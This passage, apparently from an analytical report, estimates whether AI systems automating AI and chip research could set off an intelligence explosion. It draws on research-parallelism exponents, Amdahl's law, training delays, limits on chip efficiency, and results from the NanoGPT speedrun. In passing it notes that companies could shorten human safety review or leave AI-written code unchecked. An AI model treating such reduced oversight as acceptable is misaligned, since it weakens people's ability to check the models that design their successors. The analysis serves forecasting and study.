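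In the Jones equation, the exponent λ accounts for this loss. Multiplying the number of researchers by n multiplies the rate of progress by n^λ. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers make 3.2 times the progress, and a hundred times as many make ten times. Researchers who each worked ten times as fast could make up to ten times the progress if their experiments also ran ten times as fast.

### The evidence on λ

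Economists have tried to estimate λ from records of patents, research spending and productivity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates that mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.5, though one range extends to 0.85. At 0.1, ten times as many researchers speed up progress by only 26%, while at 0.85 they speed it up sevenfold. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pools many published estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho interpret its result in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) as fairly strong diminishing returns, which suggests research effort is hard to parallelize.

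The data behind such estimates are poor. Erdil and colleagues report that they often cannot reject even λ = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. Part of the problem is deciding whose effort to count. For progress in chess programs, researchers could count the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who writes game-playing software, and in a young field the first group can grow far faster than the second. Counting the wrong people can make progress seem almost unrelated to effort, so some of the low estimates may reflect bad measurement.

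Long-run growth rates do not settle the matter either, because they determine only the ratio r = λ/β. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a well-known estimate of β = 3.1 for the whole economy assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, the same growth rates would imply a β of about 1.55, and r would not change.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, shows how loosely the evidence constrains λ. One of its calculations sets λ for software research at 0.4, which gives r = 1.25 with the model's β of 0.32. Another uses λ = 0.14, which would give r = 0.44 with the same β, so the loop would slow down. The lower figure is probably a mistake, but no measurement of λ is good enough to rule that value out.

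Even if r is known, λ still affects how quickly the loop speeds up. The table assumes that r is 1.2 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months.

| λ | Progress with 10 times the researchers | Progress with 1,000 times the researchers | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 9 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 18 years |
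| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times | 44 years |

If r is known, a low λ is therefore a reason to expect delay. But if λ also falls as the number of researchers grows, the acceleration could end.

### Whether AI copies would divide the work better

All these estimates are based on human researchers, and AI copies differ from people in ways that affect λ. When a field of human researchers grows quickly, the newcomers may be less productive than those already there, which makes added effort seem less useful than it is, whereas every copy of an AI is as able as the first. Trammell adds that new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large, one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

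On the other hand, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, but says today's are much less varied.

Trammell also argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools can raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research.

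The loop's behavior then depends on how fast such tools improve. If they improve as fast as research effort grows, the standard model's prediction holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast these tools improve. He suggests giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the effect of the problem getting harder. Economic data combine the two.

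How well research can be done in parallel probably also depends on a project's stage. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), written for a study of US Air Force research, builds a model around the idea that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. The case for them was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance. AI research has a similar structure. Thousands of copies could test different ideas in small experiments, but the company then has to combine the best ones in a single large training run, where more researchers help much less.

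### Speeding up part of a researcher's job

Amdahl's law applies to a researcher's tasks as well as to a computer program. John Maxwell's 2012 essay *Why AI may not foom* divides a programmer's work into steps such as choosing a feature, reading the existing code, writing the new code and finding bugs. If reading code takes 5% of the time, making that step instantaneous speeds up the programmer by only about 5%. Maxwell concludes that a large gain requires radical improvements to almost every part of the work.

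Amdahl's law assumes that a job always needs the same mixture of tasks. In practice, researchers can change the mixture, for instance by writing quick programs to test ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one is best. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is zero, extra units of one input are useless without the other, as with left and right shoes.

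Tadepalli gives a version of Amdahl's law that allows for substitution. If AI does a share α of research tasks at unlimited speed, people do the rest, and the elasticity σ is below 1, then

maximum gain in research output = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law, so automating half of the tasks at most doubles output, and automating 90% multiplies it by at most ten. With σ = 0.5, the limits rise to factors of 4 and 100. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

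Data from Anthropic offer a rough test. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published Thomas Kwa's analysis of what this implies about research. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI did not help with the other half. Under these assumptions, if σ is 1, researchers' total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

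Other values of σ give almost the same answer:

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up of an hour's coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in researchers' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The answer hardly changes because researchers choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they cut back on coding as it gets faster. They could then merge eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also free most of their coding time for other tasks. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

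At σ = 0, even unlimited coding could at most double the amount of code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa considers any σ below 0.5 implausible, since it would mean that AI speeds up coding more than 23-fold and that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding. If Kwa is right, the strict form of Amdahl's law underestimates how much research can speed up.

Kwa's conclusion that output more than doubled depends heavily on the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time, and he is very unsure of that figure. If coding took 30%, the σ = 1 formula gives a rise of only 1.9 times.

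AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR experiment, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Kwa assumes that AI makes code 1.83 times as long, and that it speeds up routine code more than important code, he estimates that it raises output between 1.84 and 2.08 times. The extra code may also be barely useful, and researchers may write it because they enjoy it. Kwa still settles on an increase in output of about 2.5 times. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5 times than eight times, which by the same formula would raise output only 1.6 times.

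Kwa's figures describe an effect similar to speeding up every researcher at every task. At λ = 0.5, a company would need about eight times as many researchers to match a 2.83-fold speed-up. Overall AI progress would rise by less than researchers' output because it also depends on compute for experiments. Under a formula that Kwa quotes, the overall gain would be 1.77-fold.

### What sets the generation time

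Training is often the longest stage in each round of the loop, and faster researchers alone do not shorten it. Forethought says the most powerful models need several months of continuous computing in large data centres, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) also gives a training time of months. Leading companies rarely publish more exact figures.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how such a wait affects growth. It adds a fixed delay to the standard equation, so that a better algorithm speeds up research only once a model that uses it is at work. Any fixed delay rules out a mathematical singularity, as Ord's theorem would suggest. But if r is above 1, growth is still very fast, because in the long run each delay period multiplies the exponent of efficiency by r. With r = 1.2 and a delay of six months, an efficiency of 10⁶ would become 10^7.2 after six months and about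 10^12.4 after two years.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms can reduce the delay by shortening training. Suppose runs take two months and efficiency improves thirtyfold. A company could cut the next run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They also expect companies to value short runs more during a software intelligence explosion, when a model would soon be out of date. Some improvements, such as better prompts, short periods of extra training, or better software around the model, don't need a long run. They conclude that training time would probably delay the explosion rather than prevent it.

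Past progress supports the technical part of this reply. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so a run that once took a week would take about 14 minutes. Yet the largest runs still take months, because companies have used these gains to train better models instead of finishing sooner.

But efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to improve models. A thirtyfold gain is about 4.9 doublings, and making the run three times shorter uses up 1.6 of them. If only the rest increased the supply of AI research labour, an r of 1.2 would act like an r of about 0.8, and the loop would slow. Forethought acknowledges that keeping r above 1 might rule out making runs shorter and shorter. It also assumes too quickly that if runs keep getting shorter, they will eventually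 take almost no time. Runs could keep shrinking without ever falling below 30 days, for example by lasting 60, 45, 37.5, then 33.75 days, and so on.

Experiments also take time, particularly when each one depends on the result of the last. A chain of ten one-week experiments takes ten weeks, even if a company has enough chips to run hundreds of such chains at once. The company could save time by running the follow-up to every possible result in advance. If each experiment has three possible results, finishing two stages in one week would take 4 experiments instead of 2, but finishing all ten stages would take 29,524 instead of 10.

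The remaining delay is human review, in which people check code, interpret results and decide whether a new model is safe to use. Suppose a round consists of 60 days of training, 30 days of experiments and 10 days of review. If training becomes three times as fast and experiments ten times as fast, the round shortens from 100 days to 33, and review's share of it rises from 10% to 30%. Kwa notes that when AI writes code fast enough, researchers no longer have time to read any of it. They then have to slow down, leave code unchecked or let another AI check it.

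### Limits of hardware and limits of organisation

Hardware sets a minimum length for a training run, but today's runs take far longer. With enough chips, the earlier example of a run on 100 trillion tokens would take about 70 minutes at Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's minimum time per step. A run takes months because the company has a limited number of chips and chooses to train the best model it can with them. More chips would shorten runs, but at a rising price.

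Some experiments form a chain, in which each depends on the results of the one before. Faster processors would shorten each experiment, and more chips would allow more chains to run at once, but neither would reduce the number of experiments in a chain. Researchers with better judgement might need fewer experiments, so this limit could loosen as AI becomes more capable, even if the hardware stays the same.

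Duplicated work, poor coordination and slow review are organisational limits that may be as serious as hardware limits, and buying chips does not remove them. If λ is low mainly because researchers repeat each other's work, better ways of sharing plans and results could raise it without new chips. A company could shorten human review even sooner by checking less, but it would then know less about the model that designs the next one.

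## How much better chips can get, and how quickly

The cost of more compute will depend partly on how much better chips can still get. The laws of physics set one limit, and today's chipmaking technology sets a tighter one. The time needed to design and make a chip limits how quickly chips can approach either.

### What physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit, a single yes-or-no value, must release a minimum amount of heat:

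minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

T is the temperature above absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. When a logic gate takes in two bits and puts out one, the output isn't enough to work out both inputs, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for losing that information.

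Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The real gap is smaller, because each operation erases many bits. If it erases a few hundred, chips could become roughly a million times more efficient. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the same estimate.

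A millionfold gain is probably optimistic for chips that erase bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, which would reduce the possible gain to between 10,000 and 100,000 times. Reversible computing could in principle avoid the limit, because it recovers most of the energy in each bit instead of releasing it as heat. However, engineers would have to redesign chips substantially.

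### How far ordinary silicon can go

Almost all chips today use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it can become by adding up two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

The wires probably use more energy than the transistors. By the paper's rough figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy used by the wires, because a wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly depends on its width.

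Since nobody knows how far engineers can improve each quantity, Ho and colleagues gave each one a range and drew thousands of random combinations. The voltage is about 0.7 volts today, and they used a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Lowering it to 0.1 volts would cut the energy lost in wires by a factor of 49, but clock speeds stopped rising because the voltage had become difficult to lower.

The middle estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. The estimate leaves out several technologies that might do better, including reversible computing, light-based connections, and chips that calculate inside their memory.

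Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if chips were free, the total cost would fall only elevenfold, and further savings would have to come from better efficiency or cheaper power.

### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. It also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because it implies only 29% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a rate of 34% a year for whole supercomputers. At these rates, chipmakers would use up the 207-fold gain 16 to 21 years after the H100's release, between about 2038 and 2043.

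Performance per dollar has risen faster. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. That rate partly reflects when buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as they switched. Comparing individual chips over a longer period gives a steadier, lower rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, offers about 3.6 times the performance per dollar of its A100, from 2020, or about 29% more each year.

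### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on that little power. How the brain's energy efficiency compares with a chip's depends on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

A common way to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain is to count the signals between its neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, and each carries a signal about once a second on average, or perhaps a tenth as often. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

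| Brain's operations per second | Operations per joule | Efficiency compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | About a third |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 35 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,500 times |

Even this range may be too narrow. Neurons might do important work that signal counts miss, or much of their activity might make no difference to thought. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He also thought there was a small chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. Forethought assumes that human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations in total, or about 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years.

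Ho and colleagues' middle estimate for CMOS is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, which they consider similar in precision to the brain's. That nearly equals the most efficient brain in the table. But an AI does not have to run on the brain's 20 watts. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, 100 H100s running at full speed could match its arithmetic for about $7 an hour in electricity at the 2023 price. The cost would be higher in practice because the chips would usually run well below full speed and they store most of their data much farther from where the arithmetic is done than the brain does.

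### Are the gains nearly exhausted?

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that hardware has almost stopped improving and that AI will therefore never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do everything people can do, including physical work. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is an expert on running AI models with low-precision numbers. His argument goes roughly as follows:

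1. Steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources.
2. Chips used to improve exponentially, so steady spending was enough to pay for that progress.
3. Performance per cost peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic.
4. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack will also run out, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.
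5. Further progress will therefore soon cost too much, and even a superintelligence could not restart it, because today's chips and model designs are already close to the physical optimum.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later. The company's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that better software could get much more out of existing hardware, because training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed and inference often less than 10%. Fu also argued that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, and that the effects of clusters of more than 100,000 new ones were not yet visible.

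Fu's argument about unused capacity supports a large gain, but engineers can make it only once, so Dettmers could fairly call it another one-off feature. Raising use from 20% to 100% of capacity would be a fivefold improvement, equal to about four years of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. Memory and communication make 100% unattainable in practice.

Later evidence counts more strongly against Dettmers's claim that chips have stopped improving. The GB300's 3.6-fold advantage over the A100 is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. Lower precision alone cannot explain this advantage, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score.

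Dettmers was right about some of the details. Epoch AI agrees that chipmakers have made most of the easy gains from lower precision, and that little or no room is left below 4 bits. He was also right to emphasize moving data, but hardware got better at this in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It is too early to judge whether improvements to racks will run out by the end of 2027.

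Fu's expectations have proved more accurate. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, and engineers sharply raised the speed of at least one model on an unchanged Nvidia rack within about a month. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate The MAD Podcast recorded in January, Fu also said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the programs that control a chip's arithmetic in detail. If so, AI has begun to help close the utilization gap he described.

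Even if chips had stopped improving, Dettmers's conclusion about AGI would also depend on existing hardware not being good enough. The brain comparison gives little support for this claim. Dettmers argues that human brains cannot grow because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food for two larger brains, but data centres are not limited by digestion. In March 2025 xAI's Colossus supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts, enough to power 15 million brains.

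Dettmers also points out that small Chinese companies reached the frontier without vast resources, which is hard to reconcile with his view that progress demands exponentially more resources. His argument about physical work is stronger, because data for training robots is expensive to collect and better chips do not change that. But an intelligence explosion could begin with research done entirely on computers, so a shortage of capable robots would not prevent it from starting.

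### Two hardware loops

Forethought describes two ways AI could improve its own hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does all the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Existing factories then produce better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

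| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Main delays | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | Years to build new factories |
| Remaining gain | About 100-fold with current technology, a millionfold near Landauer's limit | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |
| Chance that the loop speeds up by itself | About 65% | About 80% |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the probabilities do not account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Its estimate of a hundredfold gain with current technology agrees with the middle estimate of Ho and colleagues.

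The case for the chip-technology loop rests on past hardware research. Each doubling of research effort has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, far more than the one doubling the loop needs to speed up. Forethought expects a lower figure in future, because part of that effort was equipment and materials rather than thinking, and because returns should fall as chips approach their limits.

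The argument for the chip-production loop is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and better robots can build even more, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Still, the 100,000-fold figure is enormous. AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025. If the total was 30 gigawatts, 100,000 times that would be about 150 times as much energy as humanity now uses for everything. Growth on that scale would meet obstacles that have little to do with chips, such as land and waste heat.

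### AI in chip design in 2026

The chip-technology loop has partly begun. OpenAI used AI to help design Jalapeño, its first chip for running models. AI tested possible layouts, shortened the rounds of measurement and checking, and improved the circuits for arithmetic. OpenAI says it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months, starting when the first team members were hired. They still call that extremely fast and rank the chip among the industry's best, which is unusual for a company's first attempt. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says that AI is also cutting other companies' design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year.

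Jalapeño also shows that faster design would not shorten the manufacturing, testing and installation that follow. By SemiAnalysis's dates, work began in mid-2024, which puts tape-out in late 2025. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had begun testing the chip and planned to use it later that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The steps after design therefore take most of a year or more.

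The startup Architect Labs announced in August that its AI had designed and checked an AI chip, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification by two human engineers. The design was running on a reprogrammable chip used for prototyping, so the two weeks exclude manufacturing. In November, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) described Frostbite, a processor that did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional one. It was also tested before manufacturing, and its advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 programs that AI had not tuned for it.

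Chip design still depends heavily on human engineers and older software. The three main makers of chip-design software all sold AI agents by September 2026, but Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that the agents "all answer to older tools". About a week later, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that OpenAI and Synopsys, one of the three companies, were building a specialized model to operate such tools. Training data is another obstacle because most real designs remain inside chip companies, according to 虎嗅网. This supports Forethought's prediction that chip research will be harder to automate than AI research.

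These examples all concern design, the fastest part of the hardware loops. Making more chips depends on a longer chain of companies. TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory these chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Epoch AI notes that output grows only as fast as the slowest link, which was probably memory in late 2025. Still, with people rather than AI doing most of the work, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, through both higher spending and better chips.

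### Why slow hardware means delay

Suppose each new generation of chips doubles efficiency and takes 12 months to design and another 12 to make and install. If efficiency can improve 207-fold, reaching that limit takes 7.7 doublings, or a little over 15 years. If AI cuts design time to zero but cannot shorten manufacturing or installation, it takes a little under 8 years. AI could also speed up progress by making each generation a larger improvement, or by finding faster ways to build and equip factories.

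Slow hardware could block an explosion permanently only if something else also went wrong. The gains from each generation might shrink to almost nothing near today's level, as Dettmers expects, although the record since 2018 contradicts this. Investors might also stop paying for new generations before AI earns enough to cover their cost. This risk is more serious because factories take years to build, and companies must commit the money long before they know what the chips will be worth.

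If CMOS efficiency reaches a ceiling at 207 times the H100's and no other technology replaces CMOS, better chips would stop contributing to growth, though companies could still build more chips. In one of Forethought's scenarios, better software multiplies effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down. The hardware loops drive growth later, somewhat slowly at first because of their long delays, but eventually extremely fast. In that scenario, people would live for years with AI far more capable than today's before the fastest growth began.

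## Whether better algorithms alone can sustain the loop

If better chips take years to arrive, an intelligence explosion that starts before then must rely mostly on better software. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) that software might be the scarcer input anyway. Several writers at the time expected human-level AI to follow soon after computers matched the brain's processing power. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarizes the argument, replies that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of computer scientists 20-fold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. New algorithms seemed to be missing, and because these depend on rare insights and slow experiments, ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten.

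How an explosion would begin depends partly on whether hardware or software is scarcer. If hardware is scarce, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies, so growth will at first be no faster than the growth of hardware. If software is scarce, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing algorithm. Suppose computers become good enough in 2030, their price halves every two years, and the algorithm arrives in 2050. A budget that would have paid for one AI in 2030 then pays for about a thousand. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang, and concluded that an early explosion would probably be gradual and a late one sudden.

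This contrast is less clear for modern AI, because a company that can barely afford to train the first human-level AI will still have enough chips to run many copies of it. Even an early explosion could therefore begin with an overhang. Counting copies might overstate its size, though. Forethought warns that the first such systems may need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

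An overhang is also a surplus that AI can use up only once. After that, growth on the same chips depends on finding better algorithms. Shulman and Sandberg's reason for expecting software to arrive late would apply to AI researchers too. If ten times as many people do not find insights much faster, ten times as many copies of an AI may not either, although copies that think faster might. Whether software can sustain the loop depends on how quickly algorithms improve and how much research each improvement takes.

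### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much the training compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. If a test score that took 10²⁴ operations last year takes 10²³ this year, progress was tenfold.

A 2026 review by Epoch AI describes two ways of estimating how quickly algorithms improve. One is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls from model to model. The other is to fit an equation linking compute, performance and release date to many models at once. Most central estimates for language models are between a 3-fold and a 20-fold gain in efficiency per year. The review's author guesses about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. If the rate held for three years, software would become 8 times as efficient at the bottom of that range and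 125,000 times as efficient at the top.

The range is so wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and few benchmarks stay hard enough to track progress for many years. With few models to compare, one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year. The statistical method tends to assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist who works on these estimates, argued that this assumption could make one estimate as much as nine times too fast.

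A simpler comparison suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 2–5 a year. None of these methods fully captures progress in the later stages of training, where models learn to reason, because too little public data exists on the compute those stages use.

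Much of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI's review suggests that better data may account for most of it, but doesn't estimate the share. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and rebalance the text, and write new material for the tasks they want a model to perform.

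One technique, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but somebody still has to train the first model that has it. A loop that relied heavily on distillation would therefore gain many more AI researchers, but they would be no better than the existing ones.

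The review's second explanation is that a few algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, part of the measured progress comes from companies using more compute, and would not occur in a loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

### What people and AI agents found in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids some of these complications. Contestants train a small language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as they can on eight H100 chips. The task and the hardware stay the same, so better data and bigger machines explain little of the progress.

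*Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) examines the contest's history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, METR's researcher classified every record by how deep the idea behind it was and where that idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
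|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to roughly the full 31. Most of the gain therefore came from ideas that already existed elsewhere, especially in the early records, when contributors were catching up with the rest of the field. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about a 21-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ones. One contributor got a 30% speed-up mainly by switching to a newly released library. Deep ideas may matter more outside the contest, though. Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters, came from the contest's third record, and the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 later adopted it. Inventions also became more common over time and accounted for a third of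 the records after the first 20.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. These agents made memory access more efficient, combined several calculations into one and adjusted training schedules. One agent, Station, found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but they resembled recent human ones. Four cases are also too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. METR could not tell how much people had guided the agents, how much compute the agents had used or how often the agents had failed. METR (2026) warned in July that reports of AI contributions to such problems are biased towards successes.

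METR later estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR based the estimate on interviews with two leading contributors and on an AI model's judgement. At that rate, the 33-fold gain reached by then would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's full-time work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

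Agents given more compute have since done better. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week test on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. In a later Prime Intellect comparison, agents started from 3,290 steps and tried to match a human record of 2,600. The best, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. AI can do some of this work by itself, but a small training run gives a clear score within minutes, and much of frontier research has no test that needs so little time and compute.

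The contest also suggests slower progress than Epoch AI's tenfold guess. Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, who describes his analysis in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, separately compared recent records with the training of the original GPT-2 in 2019. Both found that the arithmetic needed had fallen by a factor of only about 1.6–1.7 a year. One would expect this if much of the faster progress elsewhere came from better data and larger runs. Small models may also have had less to gain.

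### How researchers estimate r

A fast rate of progress cannot show by itself that the loop would accelerate, because a rapidly growing workforce may be producing it. Estimating r, the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort, means comparing the two growth rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

When algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for some time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought's roughest example covers computer algorithms of all kinds. Their efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while American employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year, so r was about 4.

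Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote that 2025 analysis, give more weight to image recognition, where the record is better and their figure is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning to play Atari games from less data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

They then adjusted for what such figures omit. Better prompts, extra training and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training methods, and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures partly miss, might double it again. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then reduced the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year, while in an explosion on fixed chips computing power would not grow. All three adjustments are judgements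 rather than measurements, and the last matters most because it moves the range from almost entirely above the threshold to both sides of it.

The two ends of the final range for r lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 30 days and nothing is lost by dividing the research among many copies. With r = 2, the next three doublings take 21, 15 and 11 days, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after about 100 days. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The loop slows down, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in ten months.

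### The argument from diminishing returns

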